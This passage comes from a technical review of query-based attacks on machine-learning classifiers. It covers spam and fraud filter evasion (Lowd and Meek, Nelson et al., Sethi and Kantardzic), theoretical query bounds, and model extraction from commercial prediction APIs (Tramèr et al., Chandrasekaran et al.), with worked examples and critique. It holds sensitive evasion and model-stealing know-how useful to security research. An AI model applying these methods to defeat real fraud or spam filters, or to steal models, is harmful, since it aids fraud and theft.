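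Lowd and Meek tested an optimised version of this search on two linear spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model. They trained both, using almost 290,000 features, on 500,000 Hotmail messages hand-labelled by their recipients, and set both to flag 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated spammer could add or remove words from one of three lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common English words in the training data, or 1,000 random English words. They ran the search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

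| Filter and word list | Median words changed | Median cost relative to MAC | Median probes | Most probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
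| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

Every run that started ended at or below 1.5 times the MAC. However, 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs could not start, because swapping words in the body of the two initial messages produced no informative pair. The table excludes these runs. Lowd and Meek expect that another pair of messages would usually solve the problem, which seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

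The spammer did almost as well without learning most of the filter. A list of 1,000 common words covers about a third of one percent of the features. Against the maximum entropy filter, a spammer using this list changed 12 words, compared with 10 using the whole dictionary, and sent about a twelfth as many probes. A surrogate built from what this spammer learned would contain almost no information about the other 289,000 features.

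The two filters flag the same share of legitimate mail, but the spammer had to change two to three times as many words to evade naive Bayes as to evade the maximum entropy model. Lowd and Meek attribute this to the maximum entropy model having more large weights, so a few well-chosen words are enough. A defender who compared only error rates would miss the difference.

On a conference poster, Lowd and Meek called the algorithms practical and suggested running the queries in parallel. That is optimistic for the dictionary runs, where a typical spammer would need to send a hundred thousand or more test messages. But they designed the method to be easy to analyse, and they say domain knowledge can considerably reduce the number of queries.

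### Searching by cost instead of by weight

In *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) dropped the step of estimating the weights. Their method also covers many filters with curved boundaries, because it requires only that one of the two classes, accepted or blocked, form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Both classes are convex for a linear filter, and the accepted class is convex for a detector that accepts everything within a certain distance of normal traffic.

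The problem is easier when the blocked class is convex. In the example with capitals and links, if every percentage point of change costs 1, the messages within cost C of the ideal spam form a diamond centred on it. Each of the four corners differs from the ideal spam in only one feature. If the filter blocks all four corners, it also blocks everything inside the diamond, because the blocked class is convex, so the MAC is greater than C. If it accepts any corner, the MAC is at most C.

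At C = 10 the filter blocks all four corners. At C = 30 it still blocks the spam with links cut to 20%, but accepts the one with no capitals. The MAC therefore lies between 10 and 30. The spammer can also stop testing cuts to links alone, because every smaller cut lies on the line between two blocked messages. The spammer next tries a cost of √(10 × 30) ≈ 17.3, where the filter blocks the message with fewer capitals, and then 22.8, where the filter accepts it. This narrows the range to between 17.3 and 22.8, which contains the true MAC of 20.

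None of these probes measured the weight of links. A copy that ignored links and blocked every message with more than 10% capitals would fit all the answers. If messages were spread evenly from 0 to 100% on both features, that copy would recognise only about half of the messages that the filter accepts. It would still give exactly the right disguise, which is all the spammer needs. Sethi and Kantardzic likewise found high evasion rates with poor surrogates in their experiments on ten classifiers.

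With D features the diamond has 2D corners, so L rounds of the search take at most 2DL probes. If the first bounds on the MAC differ by a factor of a thousand and the spammer wants to be within 10% of it, seven rounds are enough, or at most 280 probes for 20 features and 14,000 for a thousand. Nelson and colleagues also give a refined search that needs on the order of L + D√L probes, fewer than Lowd and Meek's method needs for linear filters. The gain depends on the precision. For 20 features and seven rounds, their bound for the refined search is 287 probes, compared with 280 for the simple one. Getting within 5% of the MAC takes an eighth round, which raises the bounds to 288 probes for the refined search and 320 for the simple one.

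They also prove that when the blocked class is convex, any method needs at least D probes, and at least L, to guarantee a near-optimal message. With fewer probes than features, the blocked probes can all lie in a flat slice of the input space. The spammer then cannot tell a filter that blocks a wide region in every direction from one whose blocked region is thin outside that slice, and the optimal disguises for the two differ.

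*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010), a longer version of the paper, uses the version space to contrast evasion with active learning. Someone copying the filter wants the remaining candidates to agree on as many inputs as possible. An evader needs just one message that, under every remaining candidate, is accepted and is nearly the best the evader could send. The candidates may disagree about everything else. Copying can therefore take far more queries than evasion. Nelson and colleagues cite a result by Rademacher and Goyal that estimating a general convex boundary takes a number of queries exponential in the dimension.

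The guarantee weakens quickly when the accepted class is the convex one. That class can extend into the side of the diamond without touching a corner, so finding every corner rejected doesn't show that the whole diamond is rejected. Detectors that learn what normal behaviour looks like and reject the rest often fall into this case. Nelson and colleagues handle it by taking random walks inside the accepted region and repeatedly cutting away the part farther from the ideal message. Each round of the search takes on the order of D⁵ probes, ignoring logarithmic factors. D⁵ is 3.2 million for 20 features and 10¹⁵ for a thousand. This growth is polynomial, but no spammer could send that many messages.

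The number of probes needed also depends on how the spammer measures cost. If cost is straight-line distance instead of the sum of the changes, the messages within a given cost form a ball, and the largest ball that fits inside a diamond of radius 1 has a radius of 1/√D. With a hundred features, checking the corners therefore leaves the MAC uncertain by a factor of ten. Nelson and colleagues show that closing this gap can take exponentially many probes, even when the blocked class is convex. All these results assume that the filter is fixed and never errs at random, and that the spammer can write a message for any combination of feature values.

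### When the attack must work on most inputs

A spammer with one message to send needs only one disguise for it, but other attackers want a rule that works on nearly any input. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) proves lower bounds on the number of probes these attackers need. The attacker in the paper has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples. After q probes, the attacker must commit to a rule that moves each input by at most a distance ε. The attack succeeds if, for 99% of the training sets that could have arisen, the rule causes the classifier to err on at least half of the inputs that lie within ε of an error.

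The bound comes from counting. The answers to q yes-or-no probes can come out in at most 2^q ways, so the attacker has at most 2^q rules to choose from. Suppose that no single rule works against more than a fraction s of the classifiers that training could have produced. Then 2^q rules cover at most a fraction 2^q × s of them, and therefore

q ≥ log₂(0.99 / s)

If each rule works against at most one classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 probes. Głuch and Urbanke describe this as a bound in terms of the entropy of the decision boundary. The more the boundary depends on chance details of the training data, the smaller the fraction of classifiers that any one rule works against.

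In one of their two synthetic tasks, the dependence on accidents is very strong. Two parallel lines, each of length m, run a distance z apart, and the inputs on each line form a separate class. The learner receives 2m random examples, about one per unit of length on each line, and gives each new point the label of its nearest example (the 1-nearest-neighbour rule). This mostly works, but where the upper line happens to have a long gap between examples, the nearest example to a point in the gap may be on the lower line, so the boundary bulges upwards.

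The attacker may move each point by z/10. A point moved straight towards the other line is still 0.9z away from it, so it reaches a bulge only if no example of its own class lies within about 0.89z on either side. If z = 3, a gap must be at least 5.4 units long, and roughly one in two hundred is that long. Gaps in distant places are independent, so probing one place gives no information about the others. Głuch and Urbanke prove that the number of probes needed grows in proportion to m, the number of training examples per line.

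If the learner fits a straight line to the same data, the attacker can recover the line with two binary searches, however large m is. The task and training examples are unchanged, so the learning algorithm alone determines whether the classifier has many independent weak spots or a single boundary with two parameters.

The theorem for nearest neighbours is weaker than it seems. It requires the attacker to achieve a share 1 − λ of the greatest possible damage, rather than the half in the general definition. Głuch and Urbanke give no numerical value for λ, which depends on z. The value matters a great deal because moving every point straight across, without any probing, is already a good attack. For z = 3, a rough calculation that treats the opposite line as solidly covered with examples suggests that this attack achieves about four fifths of the maximum damage, so the long search can add only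 about one fifth.

Their second task uses a network to separate two concentric spheres in d dimensions. They prove a bound proportional to d only for a simplified model of the network's errors, and conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. They also derive a bound for a broad class of learning algorithms, but it rises only logarithmically with accuracy. If a fifth of the inputs are open to attack and one in a million is misclassified, the bound guarantees at best that an attacker will need about sixteen probes. The result is interesting as a theory of what makes classifiers hard to attack, but a defender could hardly rely on so small a margin.

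The two lines also show that a high-fidelity copy of a classifier may not help an attacker evade it. With z = 3, an attacker who knows the task can draw a straight boundary midway between the lines and have a copy with more than 99.7% fidelity before sending any probes. The fidelity curve is therefore flat from the start, yet the copy contains none of the classifier's errors. Finding one error by probing randomly placed points, each moved straight across, takes about 250 probes on average, whatever the length of the lines. Finding nearly all of them takes a number of probes proportional to m, which could be millions.

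For the spammer with the diamond, the order is reversed. After a few rounds, further queries barely reduce the number of words the spammer must change, though half of the accepted messages are still unknown. A defender therefore can't infer that evasion has levelled off because a surrogate's fidelity has, or that the filter is safe because fidelity is low. The defender would have to measure progress toward the attacker's actual goal, which for a spammer is getting a message through with as few changed words as possible.

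## Ten classifiers and a knee near 1,500 probes

Lowd and Meek's spammer had one message to disguise. Sethi and Kantardzic study an attacker who wants to get many different inputs past the filter and doesn't care which ones. The inputs must differ because the defender can block one that is sent repeatedly. The attacker therefore uses up to 1,000 probes to learn what the filter accepts, then sends 2,000 attack samples without further feedback.

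The phrase "critical mass" comes from a shorter paper on the same experiments. In *'Security Theater'*, Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018) observed that success rises with the number of probes and levels off once the attacker has a critical mass of samples. The longer paper puts the knee at around 1,500 probes on three datasets and recommends this kind of attack to patient adversaries who can send that many.

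### Two ways to spend a thousand probes

The attacks have three phases, which Sethi and Kantardzic call seed, explore and exploit. In the seed phase, the attacker sends random inputs until the filter has accepted one and, for the second strategy below, also rejected one. The attacker then uses up the probe budget in the explore phase and generates the attack samples in the exploit phase.

The "anchor points" strategy stays near inputs that the filter is known to accept. The attacker changes an accepted input slightly at random, probes the result, and keeps it if the filter accepts it. The changes get larger while most probes succeed and smaller when many fail. To make an attack sample, the attacker takes two of the collected inputs, changes each a little, and picks a random point on the line between them. This is very safe against a linear filter because the accepted region is convex, so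 only the small random changes can cause a failure.

The "reverse engineering" strategy tries to learn the boundary. Suppose the bank's filter uses two features, the amount and the distance from the cardholder's home, both scaled from 0 to 1. It rejects a payment if they add up to more than 1. The fraudster has an accepted payment at (0.2, 0.4) and a rejected one at (0.8, 0.4).

1. Find the midpoint, (0.5, 0.4). The boundary crosses the line between the two payments somewhere, and the midpoint is a reasonable first guess.
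2. Step sideways, at right angles to that line, by a random length of up to 0.25. A step of 0.2 upwards gives (0.5, 0.6).
3. Probe that point. Its total is 1.1, so the filter rejects it, and it joins the list of rejected payments.
4. Draw a new pair at random, one payment from each list, and repeat. If the fraudster draws (0.2, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.6), the next midpoint is (0.35, 0.5).

Without the sideways steps, every probe would lie on the original line, and the fraudster would locate one point of the boundary without learning its slope. After the last probe, the fraudster trains a linear support vector machine (SVM) on all the answers. The SVM looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between the two groups. The trained SVM is the surrogate, and the fraudster can test any number of candidate attack samples on it without querying the real filter.

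This is less efficient than halving because the pairs come from the whole of both lists. Old inputs far from the boundary keep being reused, and some midpoints land where the fraudster could have guessed the answer.

The two-dimensional picture also makes the method look better than it should. The maximum sideways step of 0.25 is large in a unit square but small with 57 features, where two random inputs are typically about 3.1 units apart. If the attack starts from one accepted and one rejected input, then by a rough calculation the later probes lie only about a quarter of a unit from the line joining those two seeds. The attacker therefore examines one small patch of the boundary and extrapolates from it. This can work in principle if the boundary is flat, but a five-degree error in the surrogate's tilt moves its boundary by about a quarter of a unit at a distance of three units. Sethi and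 Kantardzic report that changing the maximum step had little effect on their results.

### High evasion rates with poor copies

The ten datasets include three from security: spam (Spambase), network intrusions (KDD99), and mouse movements that distinguish people from bots (CAPTCHA). The other seven are standard test problems in which one class stands in for the "malicious" one. The hidden model in the main experiment is a linear SVM. The results are averages over 30 runs.

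| Dataset | Features | Hidden model's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Evasion, anchor points | Evasion, reverse engineering | Random probes to find seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits08 | 16 | 98% | 92% | 96% | 93% | 4.6 |
| Credit | 61 | 79% | 71% | 98% | 80% | 3.1 |
| Cancer | 10 | 97% | 95% | 99% | 99% | 42.9 |
| Qsar | 41 | 87% | 42% | 99% | 99% | 49.5 |
| Sonar | 60 | 88% | 61% | 99% | 98% | 24.0 |
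| Theorem | 51 | 72% | 57% | 97% | 87% | 4.1 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 78% | 71% | 98% | 95% | 2.9 |
| Spambase | 57 | 91% | 59% | 93% | 71% | 20.6 |
| KDD99 | 41 | 99% | 55% | 99% | 93% | 6.1 |
| CAPTCHA | 26 | 100% | 91% | 99% | 97% | 7.3 |

The mean evasion rates are 97.7% for anchor points and 91.2% for reverse engineering. The strangest result is for Qsar, where the surrogate classified only 42% of the original data correctly, worse than chance, yet 99% of the attack samples evaded the classifier. Sethi and Kantardzic take this as evidence that partial reverse engineering is enough for evasion.

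I think the last column suggests a duller explanation.

If the filter accepts a share p of random inputs, it takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 random probes on average to see both answers. An average of 49.5 probes means that the rarer answer came up about 2% of the time. That answer was almost certainly "reject", because the filter accepted 99% of the later anchor-point probes, even after those successes had widened the search to nearly its maximum. An attacker who sent only random inputs would therefore have had an evasion rate of about 98%.

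The same calculation gives about 98% for Cancer and 96% for Sonar. Without these three datasets, the mean for reverse engineering drops from 91.2% to 88.0%. Learning clearly helped on other datasets. On Diabetes, the filter accepts roughly half of all random inputs, and the attack reached 95%. On Spambase, the rarer answer came up about 5% of the time and was probably "accept", since only half of the probes near accepted inputs succeeded. The attack's 71% on Spambase is a large gain over 5%, although it is the lowest figure in the table.

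The surrogate's accuracy looks so poor because Sethi and Kantardzic measured it on the original data, which fill a tiny part of the input space, while the attack samples are spread over most of it. Oksuz and colleagues recommend testing a surrogate on uniformly sampled inputs as well as natural ones, because one that does well on natural data can miss whole branches of a decision tree. The Qsar surrogate fails on natural data but would probably do very well on uniform inputs.

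The experiments also did not test whether the attack samples would be useful to an attacker. A random list of 57 feature values that a spam filter accepts may not correspond to a message that sells anything. Lowd and Meek's cost function addressed this problem, but these experiments have no equivalent.

### Hidden models that a straight line cannot copy

Sethi and colleagues repeated the attacks on four nonlinear models, still with a linear surrogate. Averaging their figures over the ten datasets gives:

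| Hidden model | Anchor points | Reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 97.7% | 91.2% |
| Nearest neighbours (k = 3) | 97.0% | 92.9% |
| SVM with a curved boundary | 93.0% | 85.5% |
| Random forest (50 trees) | 89.5% | 72.6% |
| Decision tree | 82.8% | 62.2% |

A small example shows how a mismatch between surrogate and target creates a plateau. Suppose a decision tree accepts a payment only if the amount and the distance are both below 0.5, so the accepted region is a square in one corner of the input space. The best straight boundary accepts payments whose two features add up to less than 2/3, and it disagrees with the tree on 8.3% of all inputs. If the fraudster sends random payments from the surrogate's accepted side, 87.5% get through. More probes would not change either number, because no straight line matches the tree more closely.

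But the fraudster can still raise the evasion rate by being more cautious. If they send only payments whose features add up to less than 0.5, all of them get through. These payments are less varied, though, covering half of the tree's accepted region, compared with 78% before. A poor surrogate therefore limits fidelity much more strictly than it limits evasion.

Mismatch doesn't fully explain the nonlinear results. On Spambase, the two strategies achieved 8% and 11% against a single decision tree, but 99% and 98% against a random forest, which is made of such trees. Sethi and Kantardzic suggest that the single tree relies on a few key features, and that an attack that changes all features at random tends to miss them. The models may also differ in how they label parts of the input space that contain no training data. Most Spambase features are close to zero in nearly every email, so an input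 with random values between 0 and 1 is unlike anything in the training data, and its label depends largely on chance details of training.

A surrogate of a similar type also doesn't always work better. In *AMEBA*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Lucchese (2021) also used a linear SVM as a surrogate on Spambase, but started from real emails and changed them slightly. Contrary to their expectations, their attacks carried over less well to logistic regression, another linear model, than to two kinds of tree ensemble. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports that a mismatch in how the models were trained matters: a copy trained from scratch imitates a target trained from scratch better than one built on pre-trained weights.

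Sethi and Kantardzic also attacked models they had trained through Google's Cloud Prediction service, which didn't disclose what type of model it used. With 1,000 probes, both strategies evaded the Spambase and KDD99 models every time, and the CAPTCHA model 99% and 97% of the time. This shows that the attack works on a remote service. However, the Spambase surrogate was only 48.1% accurate, and a perfect evasion rate with such a poor surrogate again suggests that the Spambase model may have accepted nearly everything.

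### Variety, and a blacklist

So far, anchor points look better than reverse engineering by almost every measure. The argument for reverse engineering depends on the variety of its attack samples. Sethi and Kantardzic measure variety in three ways: the spread around the mean, the average distance from each sample to its five nearest neighbours, and the average length of a link in the shortest network that connects all the samples. The third measure detects samples that form tight clusters far apart, which the other two can miss.

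Reverse engineering scores higher on all three measures for every dataset. On Credit, the average distance to the nearest neighbours is 2.22, compared with 1.19 for anchor points, but the evasion rate is 80% instead of 98%. Part of this difference comes from the settings, because the attacker changed samples by up to five times as much in the reverse-engineering attacks and relied on the surrogate to catch the failures. When the anchor-point attacker used equally large changes on Credit, Theorem and Spambase, the evasion rate fell rapidly, so an attacker who wants varied samples is better off learning the boundary.

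To see whether variety matters, Sethi and Kantardzic simulated a blacklist. The defender stored the first 2,000 attack samples and blocked any new input within 0.1√d of one of them, where d is the number of features. The attacker, unaware of this, generated 2,000 more. The blacklist stopped 45% of the anchor-point attacks on average. On eight of the ten datasets, it stopped none of the reverse-engineering attacks.

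This result is unsurprising because even 2,000 blocked neighbourhoods cover very little of the input space. With 60 features, the blocking distance is 0.77, while two random inputs are typically 3.2 apart, and the reverse-engineering samples are spread almost as widely as random ones. Enlarging the neighbourhoods would block legitimate customers too. Sethi and Kantardzic don't present the blacklist as a serious defence. They and their colleagues later designed classifiers that detect attacks and recover from them, in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018).

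### Why success stopped at 85%

Reverse engineering did worst on Credit, Theorem and Spambase, so Sethi and Kantardzic gave the attacker more probes on these three. They report a knee at around 1,500 probes for all three, after which the evasion rate was 85% and further probes had little effect on evasion or variety.

The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. The evasion rate on Theorem was already 87% with 1,000 probes, so the extra 500 gained nothing, and any knee must come earlier. The shorter paper names a different three datasets, Cancer, Theorem and Spambase. This is probably a mistake, since the evasion rate on Cancer was 99% and could hardly have risen to 85%. That leaves two datasets on which the rate rose between 1,000 and 1,500 probes, from 80% on Credit and from 71% on Spambase.

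Sethi and Kantardzic attribute the plateau to PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a theory that gives the number of examples a learner needs to get its error below a chosen level with a chosen probability. The theory predicts diminishing returns, but if the surrogate's model family contains the hidden model, the predicted error keeps falling towards zero and the curve flattens near 100%. A plateau at 85% requires a hidden model that the surrogate cannot represent.

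Here the surrogate could represent the hidden model's boundary, because both were linear. The three datasets were chosen for their low scores against the linear SVM, and the shorter paper reports its plateau in the section on linear hidden models. A linear surrogate's inability to copy a curved boundary therefore explains the results for the trees and forests, but not the knee. Sethi and Kantardzic suggest that Credit and Theorem are hard because a linear model fits the original data badly, and a copy can only be as good as the original. That would limit the copy's accuracy but not its fidelity, because a flat boundary perfectly separates the hidden model's answers, including its mistakes.

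1,500 probes are also enough for a boundary of this size. By the rough d/ε rule for random examples, a linear model with 57 features should have an error of about 4% after 1,500 probes. If the attacker could probe in any direction, the method of Chen and colleagues, which halves one angle at a time, would need 952 probes to find the direction of a hyperplane through the origin in 57 dimensions to within 0.01. *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis* reports that, in 25 dimensions, its synthesised queries reached an error of 0.0001 with less than 3% of the queries that uncertainty sampling needed.

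The probes examine only a small patch of the boundary, which may be part of the explanation. Credit, Spambase and Theorem, with 61, 57 and 51 features, are three of the four widest datasets. The fourth is Sonar, where almost any input gets through. Results also varied between runs by 0.20 on Spambase and 0.15 on Credit, compared with 0.01 for anchor points, as one would expect if they depended heavily on the attacker's two starting seeds. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in a different extraction attack. When every new query is a variation on an earlier one, the seeds determine which regions the attacker sees, and a larger budget may not help. If that happened here, a fresh pair of seeds would help more than another 500 probes from the old pair.

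The ceiling could also come from the exploit phase. Evasion levelled off at the same 85% on three different datasets, which suggests a shared cause, and all three attacks used the same large random changes to generate their samples. The printed algorithm makes these changes without a final check against the surrogate, although the accompanying text implies there was one. A simple test would be to run the exploit phase with the hidden model in place of the surrogate. If evasion still stops at 85%, no amount of probing could have raised it.

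Alternatively, there may be no plateau. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) trains logistic-regression surrogates to copy logistic-regression models, and its theory predicts that the error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of queries. At that rate, an error of 15% at 1,500 probes would be 13% at 2,000 and 11% at 3,000. On a plot with a spread of 0.1 or 0.2 between runs, this decline would look flat, and the apparent knee would move with the range of queries plotted, as it does for a 1/n curve.

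A comparison with random probing would have helped to separate these explanations. Both papers say that random probes are wasteful, but neither trains a surrogate on 1,000 of them to measure how much worse it does. The closest evidence comes from Magara and colleagues, who compared an extraction attack with and without two additions: more varied queries, and a repeated midpoint search between inputs with different answers. Together these raised fidelity by 5.9 percentage points on four datasets with continuous features, but lowered it by 1.7 points on two with only categorical features, where a midpoint has no natural meaning. The experiment doesn't test the two additions separately, and the attacker uses a surrogate of the same type as the target and receives answers that include probabilities. The results suggest that midpoint probing helps on suitable data, but they don't show how much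 it helps when the attacker sees only labels.

### What another 500 probes are worth

On Spambase, going from 1,000 to 1,500 probes raised the evasion rate from 71% to 85%. Over 2,000 attack samples, that is 280 more acceptances (1,700 instead of 1,420), or 0.56 per extra probe. The same increase in probes gained 100 acceptances on Credit, or 0.2 per extra probe, and none on Theorem.

If a probe takes the same resources as an attack sample, the Spambase attacker could have skipped the 500 extra probes and sent 500 more attack samples at the old evasion rate of 71%. That would have produced 355 acceptances, more than the 280 gained from the extra probes. The extra probes are the better choice only if the campaign runs to more than about 2,500 attack samples (355/0.14). On Credit, where the evasion rate rose by only five points, the threshold is 8,000.

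Probes beyond the knee are much less worthwhile. If another 500 probes raised the evasion rate from 85% to 86%, they would gain 20 acceptances over 2,000 samples, or 0.04 per probe, and the campaign would need more than 42,500 samples to justify them. If the plateau is completely flat, no campaign is long enough to justify more probes. The advice to reach the knee is therefore sound for an attacker with a long campaign or very cheap probes, but wrong for one who plans to send 2,000 samples and pays the same price for a probe as for a sample.

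Calzavara and colleagues studied this choice for an attacker with 1,000 queries to divide between training the surrogate and attempting evasion. Against a random forest on Spambase, with the smaller of two limits on how far an email could change, the best fixed division produced 245 successful evasions. A method that decided after every query whether to learn or attack produced 395. A smaller share of its attempts succeeded (78 to 84% across both limits, compared with 89 to 94% for the best fixed divisions), but it made many more of them, using a surrogate that was still some way short of its best.

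## Prediction services that return scores: a query count known in advance

Sethi and Kantardzic's attacker could find the point where further queries stop helping only by querying past it. An attacker who sees probabilities instead of just labels can sometimes calculate that point before sending the first query.

Suppose the bank's filter is a logistic regression that returns the probability it assigns to "accept". It computes a total t = w·x + b from the features x, weights w and bias b, then converts the total into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The attacker can recover t from p, because t = ln(p/(1 − p)), so every score gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. For example, the filter might have two features with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5.

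| Probe | Probability returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

Subtraction gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, and the attacker has the whole model. From the labels alone (accept, accept, reject), the attacker would know only that b and w₁ + b are positive and w₂ + b is negative.

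With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 probes are enough, provided that no equation follows from the others. If the third probe had been (2, 0), the attacker could have predicted its total of 4.5 from the first two answers, and w₂ would still be completely unknown. Random probes avoid this problem almost surely, so the attacker doesn't need active learning and can send all the probes in one batch. After d suitable probes, infinitely many models still fit the answers. After d + 1 only one does, and further answers add nothing. This knee stays where it is however far one extends the plot. (An attacker who also saw the gradient would need only one probe.)

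Real services round their scores, so the choice of probes matters again. A small rounding error δ in p becomes an error of about δ/(p(1 − p)) in t, which is 4δ at p = 0.5 but about 1,000δ at p = 0.999. The probe (10, 0) has a total of 20.5, so a service that reports five decimals would return 1.00000, which the attacker can't invert.

### Commercial services in 2016

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision scores. The researchers trained stand-in models on public data and tried to extract them. For two-class logistic regression, d + 1 queries produced copies that agreed with the original on every input tested, natural or random. This took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per thousand queries, 113 queries cost about six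 cents. The price doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training.

On Amazon's live service, copying each of four models exactly took between 278 and 1,485 queries and cost 3 to 15 cents. For three of the models, Amazon had sorted numeric features into bins before applying the weights, so the attackers first had to find the bin edges by binary search.

With more than two classes or a neural network, the equations are not linear in the parameters, so Tramèr and colleagues fitted them by numerical optimisation. This table shows their results for a task with five classes and 105 features. Softmax regression extends logistic regression to several classes, and the network has one hidden layer of 20 units.

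| Hidden model | Unknowns | Queries | Agreement, test inputs | Agreement, random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 530 | 265 | 99.96% | 99.75% |
| Softmax regression | 530 | 530 | 100% | 100% |
| Neural network | 2,225 | 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| Neural network | 2,225 | 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| Neural network | 2,225 | 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| Neural network | 2,225 | 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

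For softmax regression, 530 queries were more than necessary. The logarithm of the ratio of two class probabilities is again linear in the features, so 106 exact answers (d + 1) would in principle determine every prediction. No such formula exists for the network, and Tramèr and colleagues say they didn't know in advance how many queries it would take. Each answer contains four independent probabilities, so about 560 answers would supply as many equations as there are unknowns. The disagreement that remained at 1,112 and 2,225 queries may therefore come more from the optimiser, which can settle on a wrong solution, than from a lack of information.

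Decision trees need another method, because their scores don't change smoothly. Tramèr and colleagues used the score to identify the leaf (the end of a branch) that an input reaches. They varied one feature at a time, repeatedly halving the range to find where the score changed, and explored each new leaf until none was left unvisited. Extracting a 26-leaf tree from BigML took 1,722 queries and about 17 minutes. The attacker can't calculate this count beforehand, but knows when to stop. The method can miss branches if several leaves share a score. One tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct scores, and the copy agreed with it on 86% of random inputs. BigML also accepted queries with some features left blank. With these, the attackers needed 1,150 queries for the 26-leaf tree and recovered the 193-leaf tree completely.

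Copying a model first can save queries when an attack would otherwise need many of them. In an earlier attack on a face-recognition model, reconstructing a recognisable face of one person in the training data took about 20,600 queries, or more than 800,000 for all 40 people. Tramèr and colleagues instead copied the model with 41,216 queries and reconstructed the faces from the copy without further queries. Making the copy took about as many queries as reconstructing two faces directly, so it saves queries from the third face on.

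### When the service returns only labels

The obvious defence is to withhold the scores. Tramèr and colleagues tested this defence with a method called adaptive retraining. The attacker trains a copy on random queries, then repeatedly queries points near the copy's decision boundary and retrains it.

| Hidden model | Average queries with scores | Average queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 (exact) | 827 (over 99% agreement) |
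| Softmax regression | 260 (exact) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
| Neural network, 20 hidden units | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (98 to 99%) |

Lowd and Meek's line searches took 2,050 queries on average for the two-class models, but were more accurate than adaptive retraining once that many queries were allowed. For the networks, choosing queries near the boundary was hardly better than choosing them at random.

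Rounding the scores is a weaker defence than returning only labels. For softmax models, the attack worked as well with scores rounded to four or five decimals as with exact scores. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one using only labels.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues studied the case where the service returns only labels. Any query-synthesis algorithm is also an extraction attack, so they could use a published active-learning method for each type of model.

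| Hidden model | Method | How it picks a query | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Version space approximation | builds a probe that quickly shrinks a simplified version space | 900 for 64 features |
| Linear, 40% of labels flipped | Dimension coupling | halves one angle at a time, shifting belief instead of discarding candidates | 36,546 for 64 features |
| SVM with a curved boundary | Extended adaptive training | takes the random point closest to the current copy's boundary | 48 to 1,001 |
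| Decision tree | Importance-weighted active learning | queries more often when a tree with the opposite answer fits almost as well | 361 to 254,892 |

The two linear results are close to the best possible. Both attacks located the boundary's direction to within 0.0001. The counting argument for hyperplanes gives a minimum of about 840 yes-or-no answers at this precision in 64 dimensions, so 900 is close to the minimum.

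The other two rows are less convincing. For the curved SVMs, Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that their method needed 5 to 224 times fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive retraining. But on three of the four datasets their copies were 3 to 4 points less accurate, so the comparison doesn't show how many queries each method needs for the same result. For decision trees, they report accuracy on the task. On a survey about how people like their steak, the hidden tree was 52.1% accurate and the copy 73.1%. If both figures refer to the same test inputs, the two models disagree on at least 21% of them, so the copy reproduces the hidden tree poorly even though it is more accurate. On the two largest datasets, the method also used more than 13 times as many queries as the attack that uses leaf tags.

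Chandrasekaran and colleagues also asked whether a service could protect itself by giving some wrong answers. If it flips every label with the same probability ρ below one half, an attacker can repeat each probe and take the majority. They prove that this multiplies the number of queries by at most 8/(1 − 2ρ)² times a logarithmic factor. At ρ = 0.4, 900 queries would become up to about 1.8 million, but dimension coupling needed only 36,546. An answer that is wrong 40% of the time still carries 0.029 bits, so the minimum rises from 840 answers to about 29,000. At Amazon's price, the defence raised the cost of the attack from 9 cents to $3.65, but it also gave legitimate customers the wrong label 40% of the time.

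A subtler scheme, by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, answers each query with a slightly different, randomly drawn linear model. Customers' inputs mostly lie far from the boundary, where all these models agree. Halving methods query points close to the boundary, where about half the answers were wrong, so both linear attacks in the table failed. But Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that a cruder attack still works. It queries random points in all directions, adds up the accepted ones, subtracts the rejected ones and takes the direction of the result. It needed at most 10,000 queries to reach an error of about 0.1, and about ten million, or $1,000 at Amazon's price, to reach 0.001. They concluded that there is "no free lunch", meaning that a service may have to give up accuracy to prevent extraction. They still considered input-dependent noise the most promising defence.

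### The last layer of a language model

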